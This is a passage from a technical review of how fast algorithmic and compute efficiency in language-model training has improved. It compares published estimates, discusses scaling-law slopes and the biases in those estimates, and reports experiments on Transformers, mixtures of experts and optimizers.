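Faster efficiency gains increase this yearly rise, as in the earlier threefold example. But if a developer trains a small and a large model with the same year's methods, both have the same efficiency, so the difference between them depends only on k and the ratio of their compute.

It is easy to confuse the two slopes when a chart combines models from different years. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope of a line drawn through all of them includes some of the gains from better methods. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, a line through each year's leading model has a slope of k · (1 + log 3/log 5). If k is 0.168, that slope is about 0.28, which is two-thirds higher than k. Ho and colleagues found a bias in this direction in their own data. Their estimate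 of k rose to 0.22 when they used all models with known compute instead of single model families.

The same reasoning applies to loss. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) assumes, but doesn't test, a constant exponent of 0.063 and supposes that a developer spends the same physical resources every year. Under Lu's formula, the reducible loss falls by about 14% over ten years if the efficiency of hardware, algorithms and systems doesn't improve, about 25% if it doubles every two years, and about 31% if it doubles every 16 months. The calculation shows how much the pace of progress can vary without any change in slope.

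An acceleration over time is weak evidence that the slope has changed. Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend of the best models' capabilities in April 2024, when the yearly rise went from 0.352 to 0.689 units. With the slope k at 0.168 and compute growing fivefold a year, shifts of the curve alone could explain this if the yearly efficiency gain rose from about 1.6 times to 12 times. Doubling k instead would produce much the same trend. The break itself is also uncertain, because the method found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

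Conversely, a single change of slope, with no further inventions, can look like steady algorithmic progress for as long as compute keeps growing. In the model of AI progress in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a larger exponent has the same effect as multiplying the growth rate of investment. With the fits above, a Transformer's reducible loss falls by about 12% a year if its compute grows 4.1-fold a year. An LSTM would need its effective compute to grow 7.1-fold a year to keep up. An observer who assumed that the slope had never changed would attribute the difference to new methods that multiplied effective compute by 1.73 every year, even if nobody had invented anything since the Transformer.

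The two explanations lead to different outcomes when compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares two deliberately simple formulas for capability, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The usual formula is A × T, so better algorithms help without limit even if T is fixed. The other is min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 increases capability from 100 to 10,000 under the first formula but leaves it at 100 under the second.

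The second formula is an extreme case, and its hard stop is stricter than anything in the LSTM and Transformer fits. Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach's results "show conclusively" that the first formula is wrong, but this is a strong claim given how much those results rely on extrapolation. They also suggest that the growth of compute may have influenced which algorithms researchers found. Researchers with rapidly growing budgets have good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale, and might find different ones if their budgets stopped growing.

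## How fast has training efficiency improved, judging by published models?

Most estimates of training efficiency come from released models. Nearly all suggest that the compute needed for a given result falls severalfold each year, but central estimates for language models range from about 3 times to about 60 times. Researchers either track the least compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance or fit a formula in which performance depends on both compute and release date.

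### Tracking the least compute for a fixed result

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the first method on image recognition. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Their retrained AlexNet included the right label in its top five guesses for 79.1% of test pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection. They then trained newer networks and calculated the compute each one needed to match that score, multiplying the operations per picture by the number of pictures and the number of passes through the collection. The trend is based on the networks that needed less compute than any before them.

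By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations per pass. The compute required had halved every 16 months, so efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year.

Hernandez and Brown ran the training themselves, so they knew exactly how much compute each network used, which later studies of commercial models rarely do. Still, the 44-fold gain they measured depended on training choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Shrinking the parameter adjustments more smoothly during training often raised a newer network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold, with little effect on its final accuracy.

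The choice of accuracy target matters even more. When Erdil and Besiroglu applied the method to different ImageNet targets, the compute needed to label 60% of pictures correctly on the first guess halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. Those rates imply yearly gains of about threefold and 250,000-fold, and the second can't be a lasting trend.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher applied the same approach to language models released between 2023 and 2025. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, he found the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier one, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. In the median fit,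 the compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average, using weights Scher chose by judgement, gives 57-fold.

The estimates vary widely by score. For a score of 20, the line through eight models shows the training compute required falling 8.6 times a year. For a score of 45, the line through six models shows about 30,000 times, and for a score of 50, the line through two models shows 2.1 times. The line for 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, according to Epoch AI's estimate. Algorithms are very unlikely to have improved that much in a week. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the whole result, but when Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell only to 44.

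Ho and colleagues ran into the same problem with a different pair of models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, a fivefold efficiency gain in one month compounds to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year.

Errors in the compute estimates also bias this method towards high rates. It selects the model trained with the least compute at each level, so a model whose compute is underestimated can set the trend. An overestimate usually has no effect, unless it is for the first model to reach the level. Scher's early drafts gave about 200-fold a year because a couple of database entries were wrong. His remaining data also start too late for the lower scores. GPT-4 is the first model in the dataset to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, although weaker models trained with less compute had probably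 passed some of those levels earlier.

Scher measured what he calls "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. He distinguishes this from frontier progress, which is how much better methods increase the capabilities that the developer with the most compute can reach. Followers know the result is possible, may learn how the leader did it, and can train on the outputs of the leader's model. Catch-up can therefore be fast even if frontier progress is much slower.

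### Fitting a formula with a time term

The second method uses all the models in a dataset instead of only the cheapest ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and kept about 231 with enough information. Each had a known loss on one of three standard collections of text, a release date, a parameter count N and a number of training tokens D. The researchers then added time to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

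L = E + A/(N·e^(g·t))^a + B/(D·e^(h·t))^b

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the growth rates of efficiency for parameters and data. A model released later behaves as if it had more parameters and more training text than it has. Since training compute is roughly 6·N·D, the two gains multiply, and the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(g+h) each year.

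This formula uses the same exponents a and b for a recurrent network from 2012 and a Transformer from 2023, so it assumes that all progress shifts the scaling curve without changing the exponents. The researchers also set the irreducible loss E to zero, because their data could not determine it precisely and including it made little difference to the estimated pace of progress.

The compute needed to reach a given loss is estimated to have halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to three. Over 2014 to 2023, that rate implies a 22,000-fold saving, though no pair of models in the dataset shows a saving that large.

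The same team estimated how much the Transformer contributed. They assumed that it lowers the loss by a fixed percentage and estimated that percentage at 4.6%, equivalent to using 6.6 times as much compute at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2 times as much at 10^25. The gain hardly changes over this thousandfold range of compute because the formula uses the same exponents for Transformers and older networks. The LSTM and Transformer fits described earlier, which allow different exponents, imply a 340-fold reduction in compute at 10^22 FLOP.

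The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. The version they chose, which has fixed exponents, explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out results. Three alternatives with different kinds of scaling exponents, including exponents that change over time, typically explained between 88% and 91%. The difference is too small to rule out a change of slope.

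In the same analysis, efficiency improved much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the rates differed little when the data were split at other years. The Transformer was introduced in 2017, so the speed-up might come from a steeper scaling curve, but it might also come from more frequent improvements that shifted the curve without changing its slope.

### The same idea with benchmarks

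Loss on old collections of text is a poor measure of a modern chatbot's capability, so later studies used benchmark scores instead. Ho and colleagues used the combined capability scale described earlier, where capability = k·log(F) + b and F is training compute. They took the average k of 0.168 from the Llama families and subtracted k·log(F) from each model's capability to get b. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. They converted that rise into compute by dividing it by k and taking the exponential. The result, e^(0.297/0.168), is about 5.9, or roughly a sixfold gain a year.

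Cunningham and colleagues compare this kind of calculation to how economists estimate productivity, as the part of economic growth that labour and capital don't explain. Here, b includes everything the compute term doesn't capture, such as better data, training aimed at the benchmarks and any error in k.

Errors in k greatly affect the estimated gain. The first Llama family gives a gain of 5 times a year and Llama 2 gives 4 times, but Llama 3.1, with a k of only 0.12, gives 20 times. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out. With the higher k of 0.22 from all models with known compute, the yearly gain fell to between 2.7 and 3.5 times, depending on which models they counted as the frontier. A regression on both compute and release date gave 20 times. When they tracked the least compute needed to reach a fixed capability, as Scher did, the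 estimates ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measured AI models by their time horizon, the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time. The research organisation METR determines a task's length by timing human experts. The paper found that within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the time horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.454.

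Rounded figures show how Whitfill, Snodin and Becker get from there to a rate of progress. The best time horizon has doubled about every seven months, so its natural logarithm has grown by 1.19 a year. If time horizon scales as effective compute to the power 0.454, the logarithm of effective compute must have grown by 1.19/0.454, or 2.62, a year. If actual compute grew fourfold a year, it accounts for 1.39 of that. Better methods account for the remaining 1.23, which is a factor of e^1.23, or about 3.4, a year. With their full data, they get about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 37.

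Their two families also suggest that the slope isn't constant. The time horizon levels off slightly for the largest models, and a curve that flattens with compute fits better than a straight line. This may be partly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest one relatively short of data. Correcting for this reduced the bend but didn't remove it completely. If the true power is lower at the frontier, more of the growth in time horizons must come from better methods and less from compute. In the example above, a power of 0.35 would raise the yearly gain from 3.4 times to more than 7.

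### Current estimates

In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed these studies in a newsletter for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. His figure includes post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Most of the studies capture that stage only in part. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, which lists the group's work up to September 2026, shows no later estimate of the yearly rate.

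| Source | Performance measure | Yearly gain | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | none given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.4 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Combined benchmarks | 6 times | 1–50 across model families |
| Ho and colleagues, regression | Combined benchmarks | 20 times | 7–40 (95%) |
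| Ho and colleagues, fixed capability | Combined benchmarks | 10 times (median) | 2–400 across levels |
| Scher, fixed capability | Average of ten benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16 times (median) or 57 (weighted) | 2.1–30,000 across levels |
| Scher, overall judgement | All evidence, catch-up only | 20 times | 2–200 (80%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5 times | 2–37 (95%) |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | All evidence, with post-training | 10 times | 2–50 (80%) |

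The ranges aren't directly comparable, since some are statistical intervals, some are personal judgements and others are just the spread of results. Even the statistical intervals are sensitive to changes in the data. Ho reports that after a data update, the interval for *Algorithmic progress in language models* was 1.5 to 64, although the central estimate stayed the same.

The benchmark studies also overlap. They all rely on Epoch AI's compute estimates, and both Ho and colleagues and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker take part of their slope from Llama 3.1. The studies' rough agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Still, efficiency has probably improved by a factor of at least two or three a year. In one example, Ho compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, despite using about the same training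 compute. He calculates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year from that comparison.

Ho has doubts about his own best guess of a tenfold improvement each year. OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before DeepSeek released V3, so at that rate V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two designs don't look different enough to explain that gap. He thinks better data explain much of it, and that some older innovations save more compute at larger budgets. The second explanation would mean that the scaling slope has changed.

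### Better laboratories may choose different budgets

All the studies that fit a formula compare laboratories that chose their own compute budgets. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can badly bias the results. The formula in *Algorithmic progress in language models* treats all laboratories' methods as equally good at any given date, but some laboratories are ahead of others, and a laboratory may decide how much to scale up after seeing how well its methods work.

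A made-up example shows how much differences in methods between laboratories can distort an estimate of the scaling exponent. Suppose that loss really falls as effective compute to the power 0.1, and that each year a large laboratory uses 100 times the compute of a small one. If the small laboratory's methods are ten times as efficient, the large one has only ten times as much effective compute. An analyst who can't see the difference in methods will mistake the effect of a tenfold increase in compute for that of a hundredfold increase, and will estimate an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.1.

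The mistake then carries over to the yearly rate. If effective compute actually grows eightfold a year, the loss falls by a factor of 8^0.1. Using an exponent of 0.05, the analyst infers 64-fold growth from the same fall. Physical compute accounts for a factor of four, so the analyst attributes the remaining factor of 16 to better methods, when the true factor is two.

| Which laboratory has the better methods? | Estimated exponent | Estimated yearly gain |
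| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither (the estimate is correct) | 0.10 | 2 times |
| The small one, by ten times | 0.05 | 16 times |
| The large one, by ten times | 0.15 | none |

In the last row the error is in the opposite direction, and the analyst sees no progress. Both wrong formulas fit the data perfectly, so the analyst could not detect either error from the quality of the fit.

Either bias could occur. Laboratories with the most data may also have the best engineers, which would make estimated progress too low. But a laboratory with better methods might not need to scale up as much to stay ahead of its rivals, which would make the estimate too high. Whitfill ran simulations using the real dates and dataset sizes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, with true progress set at 45% a year. The estimate came out at 16.5% when laboratories with better methods used larger datasets, and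 at 93% when they used smaller ones. He warns that the exact numbers depend on how much he let laboratories differ.

Whitfill also looked for signs of the bias in the real estimates. Controlled experiments put the exponent for training data at about 0.37, while the fit to published models gives about 0.04. As a first guess, he suggests the growth rate may be overstated by a factor of nine. If that applied to the whole threefold yearly gain, the true gain would be about 13% a year.

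That is probably too pessimistic. The fit to published models leaves out the irreducible loss, which the experimental fit includes, and this omission alone makes the exponent much smaller. The omission should also shrink the time term, so it could distort the yearly rate by much less than a factor of nine. Whitfill acknowledges that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. His basic objection still holds, and he thinks it applies to almost every estimate from published models, including those based on benchmarks. He recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random.

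### Missing compute and targeted benchmarks

Developers of the leading commercial models often don't disclose their training compute, so the analysis leaves out many of those models. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute, but Scher had no reliable estimate of o1's compute. If o1 had been in the dataset, Grok 3 would not have started the trend for that level, and the trend would have been less steep.

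Existing estimates may leave out part of the computation. Training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, known as distillation, benefits from the compute that went into the larger model. According to Epoch AI, an early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. Counting only the small model's training makes this look like a gain of more than thirtyfold. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, and including them changed the estimated yearly gain only from 6 times to 5. But companies don't always say how they trained a model, so both estimates may include some distilled models. Scher included distilled models on purpose, since developers who are catching up will use whatever models already exist. That makes sense for measuring catch-up, but it doesn't show how much compute the first developer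 to reach a capability could have saved.

Scher's compute figures also leave out the compute models use to answer, although he scored reasoning models at their highest effort. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model costs more to run because it uses many more tokens per answer, which offsets some of the apparent saving in training.

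Training aimed at particular benchmarks could raise scores without making a model more useful. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with other benchmarks. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group, which is under three months of progress at the recent pace, and random groupings often produced differences of that size. This is reassuring, but the test is crude because developers can train for a type of task without publishing a score on it.

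### Why a fixed slope can't reveal a change of slope

Better data on compute would fix some of these problems, but it would not tell us whether the slope has changed. Compute and release date have risen together, so a formula with both can explain the same trend in many ways. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Suppose their compute grew fivefold a year, as in Epoch AI's current estimate. Any value of k then splits the 0.55 units between compute and methods:

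| Assumed slope k | Rise due to compute | Rise due to methods | Implied yearly efficiency gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 20 times |
| 0.168 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 5.3 times |
| 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 2.4 times |

All three rows fit the trend equally well. They also come close to the published results of 20, 6 and 2.7 times for the same values of k, so most of the disagreement between those estimates comes from the slope the researchers put in.

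A change in the slope would be just as hard to see. Suppose a new method makes k 10% steeper, from 0.168 to 0.185, and its line crosses the old one at 10^20 FLOP. The old method would need about 1.6 times as much compute to match the new one at 10^22 FLOP and 3.2 times as much at 10^25. If the leading models of the year all use about 10^25 FLOP, an analyst who holds k at 0.168 will record a 3.2-fold improvement in b and no change in slope. The fit will look fine because there are no models at other budgets to reveal the error.

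Letting k vary over time doesn't solve this, because a rising k and a faster rise in b still look alike in the existing data. Telling them apart requires sets of models built with old methods and sets built with new ones, each spanning very different budgets. Developers rarely release such sets, and they have little reason to train a 2019 design with a 2026 budget.

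## Have new architectures and training methods changed the slope in experiments?

Researchers can avoid the problem with published models by training an old method and a new one on the same data at several compute budgets, then comparing the two scaling lines. Most methods tested this way shift the line without changing its slope much. The clearest exception is the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Mixtures of experts probably also save more compute at larger budgets, but results for the newest optimizers conflict.

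### Early results

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu found no method that changed the exponent. They used roughly 50 years of GPU time on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they trained models on successively larger parts of a dataset, searched for the best model size for each part, and plotted the lowest error against the amount of data.

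"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" compared two word-level language models with very different internal structures, LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, on 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word dataset. Both had nearly the same exponent, 0.0656. For character-level models, the paper compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step size for each parameter. Adam lowered the error by about 5%, but the exponents were nearly the same, 0.094 for SGD and 0.095 for Adam. At those exponents, lowering the error by 5% through data alone would take about 1.7 times as much data.

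These charts have data on the horizontal axis, and two methods with the same exponent for data can have different exponents for compute. With Adam, the best model size grew as the amount of data to the power 0.92, compared with 0.78 for SGD. If training passes over the data once, compute is proportional to model size times data, and the error falls as compute to the power 0.050 with Adam and 0.053 with SGD. The difference is too small to show much, but it means the results of Hestness's group don't settle the question about compute.

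Four years later, *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) reported an exception. The two Amazon researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers to predict upcoming sound in 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands. LSTMs were better at small sizes, but Transformers improved faster with compute. The exponent on the compute-optimal frontier was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers, and both approached the same irreducible loss. Halving the reducible loss took about 64 times as much compute with LSTMs and 34 times with Transformers.

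The comparison has weaknesses. Droppo and Elibol describe a single schedule for the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) across all their models, and it may have suited one design better than the other as the models grew. They also drew the frontier using losses measured partway through training, which can differ from the losses of runs planned to end at that point.

### LSTMs, older Transformers and modern ones

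Gundlach and colleagues, whose LSTM and Transformer fits appear earlier, tested whether the same difference exists in text. They wanted to know which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold saving implied by *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

They compared a plain one-layer LSTM with two Transformers. The modern Transformer uses components that are standard today. In the older-style one, they undid four changes made since 2017:

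- the activation function, a simple non-linear step inside each layer
- normalisation, which keeps the signals passing through the network in a workable range
- the way the model represents the position of each token
- the learning-rate schedule

The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. The researchers trained them all on the same web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. For each design, they tried eight learning rates at 11 model sizes in short runs, then fitted a formula to choose the rate for every size.

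| Design | Exponent α | Coefficient A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Older-style Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

About 85% of the increase in the exponent came with the switch to Transformers, and the four later changes added little. The choice between SGD and AdamW also made little difference to the slope, although training with SGD was less stable.

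Gundlach and colleagues treat the four later changes as a constant gain. But if the difference between the exponents 0.089 and 0.093 is real, the gain would grow by a factor of about 1.1 with every tenfold increase in compute, roughly doubling between 10^16 and 10^24 FLOP. The statistical error in the exponents is at most 0.001, but the researchers think tuning, the assumed irreducible loss and the choice of data are larger sources of uncertainty.

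The LSTM's exponent is the least reliable number in the table. Little has been published on how to scale LSTMs, and the researchers acknowledge that someone might find "golden" settings that change the result. This happened with SGD, which researchers long considered unsuitable for Transformers until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with better settings. The LSTM was also trained on sequences of only 32 tokens, while the Transformers used 128, which may have held back the larger LSTMs.

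Still, several checks support the result. A two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version and had a lower exponent. Another group had found exponents of 0.092 to 0.106 for Transformers on similar text. Droppo and Elibol's speech results are also consistent with the result, even though they come from a different kind of data and a different measure of loss.

### Small gains that don't multiply

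Gundlach and colleagues also measured each invention separately. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, undid one change at a time, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A Transformer reaches that loss with about 10^15 FLOP.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- |
| Normalising before each block instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 times |
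| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation | 1.17 times |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 times |
| Best learning-rate schedule instead of the worst | under 1.05 times |

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually assume that such gains multiply. Multiplying the separate results predicts that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the older-style one, but the fitted curves give only 1.33 times. Including the switch from LSTMs, the predicted gain is 21.7 times and the measured gain is 7.9 times. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a complete Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

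The size of this effect depends on how it is measured. When the researchers measured the gains from individual training runs instead of the fitted curves, the modern Transformer was 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM and 2.7 times as efficient as the older Transformer. The 2.7 figure is much closer to 3.55.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found hardly any interaction in a similar test. In a model with about 50 million parameters, the gains were 1.84 times from layer normalisation, 1.87 times from rotary encoding, and 1.06 times from FlashAttention, a faster way of running the same calculations. Multiplied together, these come to 3.65 times, and using all three techniques at once gave 3.48 times.

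Even if they don't interact, gains of this size are far too small to explain a 22,000-fold saving. When Gundlach and colleagues combined their 7.9-fold gain with published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers, the total was about 76-fold.

### Reconstructing the progress up to 2023

Differences in slope could explain much of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that budget, moving from LSTMs to Transformers increases efficiency 352-fold, assuming that developers followed Kaplan's advice on model size and data. Switching to Hoffmann's advice multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold.

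Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. Measured this way, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain. These figures come from the paper's current version, revised in 2026, while most commentary cites larger totals from the first version.

The reconstructed gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023 averages about 2.1 times a year. The original estimate of 22,000 times is 6.5 times as large, and better data or many small improvements might explain the difference. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20 times, less than the 32-fold improvement the researchers credit to hardware over ten years.

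The total is very uncertain because it depends on extrapolating the Transformer's line by about five orders of magnitude and the LSTM's by more than eight. When the researchers made the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% larger or smaller, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Across that range, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

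The figure of 352 also uses the larger of the two counts described earlier, which is how many times as much compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. With model size and data well balanced, this count gives a gain of about 1,300 times. If a Transformer instead has to match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the rounded fits give a saving of only about 230 times.

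The reconstruction is good evidence that a steeper slope could explain most of the historical gain, but much weaker evidence that it actually did, because nobody has trained an LSTM with close to that much compute.

### Rebalancing model size and data

Switching from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's gives a different kind of scale-dependent gain. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to using small models, keeping a fixed warm-up period at the start of training, and not counting embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers. These problems mattered less in larger models, so the trend Kaplan's group measured was misleading when developers extended it.

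The formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use show how far the two recipes diverge:

| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's recipe | Hoffmann's recipe | Gain from switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^16 | 1.7 million parameters, 960 million tokens | 10 million parameters, 170 million tokens | 2.6 times |
| 10^19 | 270 million parameters, 6.2 billion tokens | 230 million parameters, 7.3 billion tokens | almost none |
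| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 18 times |

At 10^24 FLOP, Kaplan's recipe gives a reducible loss of 0.34, of which 0.31 comes from the shortage of data described earlier. Hoffmann's gives 0.22, split almost evenly between limited data and limited model size.

Under Kaplan's recipe, the part of the loss due to model size falls as compute to the power −0.25, much faster than the part due to data. The sum of two power laws with different exponents isn't a power law, so the gain becomes steady only at around 10^23 FLOP, once the data shortage accounts for nearly all the loss.

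This kind of gain can happen only once. After developers have balanced model size and data, extra compute brings no further gain from rebalancing.

### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts replaces one block in each layer of a Transformer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Developers can then add parameters without adding much compute per token. Researchers disagree about whether this saves the same factor of compute at every scale.

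In 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues predicted that ordinary "dense" Transformers would overtake mixtures of experts above about a trillion parameters. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, argued that this prediction came from assuming that every model would train on 130 billion tokens. Under that assumption, larger models get less text per parameter, and short training hurts mixtures of experts more than dense models. When the data grows with the model, the advantage of mixtures of experts grows too.

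Krajewski and colleagues trained more than 100 models with up to 3.7 billion total parameters on 16 to 130 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, each run used roughly 3 × 10^17 to 7 × 10^19 FLOP. From their fits, they estimated that a mixture of experts trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. They predicted that this multiple exceeds 40 above 10^25 FLOP.

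However, the exponents in those fits are nearly equal. Combining the terms for model size and data as before gives an α of about 0.063 for dense models and 0.065 for mixtures of experts, so most of the 20-fold gain is a shift of the curve. The gain grows beyond 20-fold partly because the exponent is slightly larger and partly because the design changes, with larger budgets favouring smaller and more numerous experts.

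The 40-fold figure also relies on an implausible irreducible loss. The fits put it at 0.47, while Hoffmann's group estimated 1.69 and Gundlach and colleagues 1.9. Irreducible loss depends on the text and the tokenizer, but such a wide gap is hard to explain by those differences. At 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the formula predicts a total loss of 1.37, well below both of the other estimates of irreducible loss. The real curves probably flatten earlier, and the gain at such compute budgets could be quite different.

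In *Towards Greater Leverage*, a larger study from the Chinese company Ant Group, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and compared designs at budgets up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. They kept the number of experts used per token fixed and varied the total from 2 to 256. The saving was greater when a smaller fraction of the experts was active, and for any given fraction it grew with compute.

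Tian and colleagues' formula predicted a more than sevenfold efficiency gain at 10^22 FLOP for a model that activates about 3% of its experts. To test this, they trained a mixture of experts with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on a trillion tokens. The mixture of experts reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This confirms the size of the gain at one budget, about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, but comparing slopes would require pairs of models at several large budgets. They left the irreducible loss out of their fits, so their exponents describe total loss.

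A 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP is hard to reconcile with a sevenfold gain at 10^22. The studies differ in their data, the design of their experts and their treatment of the loss floor. Their findings also differ on expert size. Tian and colleagues found that the best size barely changes with compute. Gundlach and colleagues took their constant factor of two from other comparisons, one of which gave both designs strictly equal resources. They note that developers have since found better ways to increase the number of experts.

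Newer theory is compatible with a gain that mostly shifts the scaling curve. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and leaves the exponents unchanged.

Counting FLOP also makes mixtures of experts look more efficient than they are, because it leaves out the memory needed to store every expert, including inactive ones, and the data sent between them. In one of the timed comparisons by Krajewski and colleagues, splitting the experts into eighths worked best, while splitting them into sixteenths added more router overhead than the finer split was worth.

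### Optimizers

Optimizers are the best candidate for a gain that shrinks with scale. Most developers of language models have used AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix and evens out each update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Developers of very large models have adopted Muon, including Microsoft for its 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites a 2025 result that Muon is twice as compute-efficient as AdamW.

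Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many such claims came from poorly tuned baselines. In one widely copied recipe, they made AdamW up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate. They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on about 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. These runs used roughly 2 × 10^18 to 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

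After tuning, no optimizer in these tests was more than 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW. The best optimizers' efficiency relative to AdamW fell from about 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion, where Muon no longer improved average benchmark scores. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. This pattern is expected if efficiency replaces compute.

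But the gain grew when Wen and colleagues used more data per parameter. Developers often train well past 20 tokens per parameter, so their gain depends on how fast they increase model size and training data. Tuning is also a problem at the largest size, 1.2 billion parameters, because the researchers predicted the settings from smaller models and ran a full check only for AdamW with the smallest amount of data.

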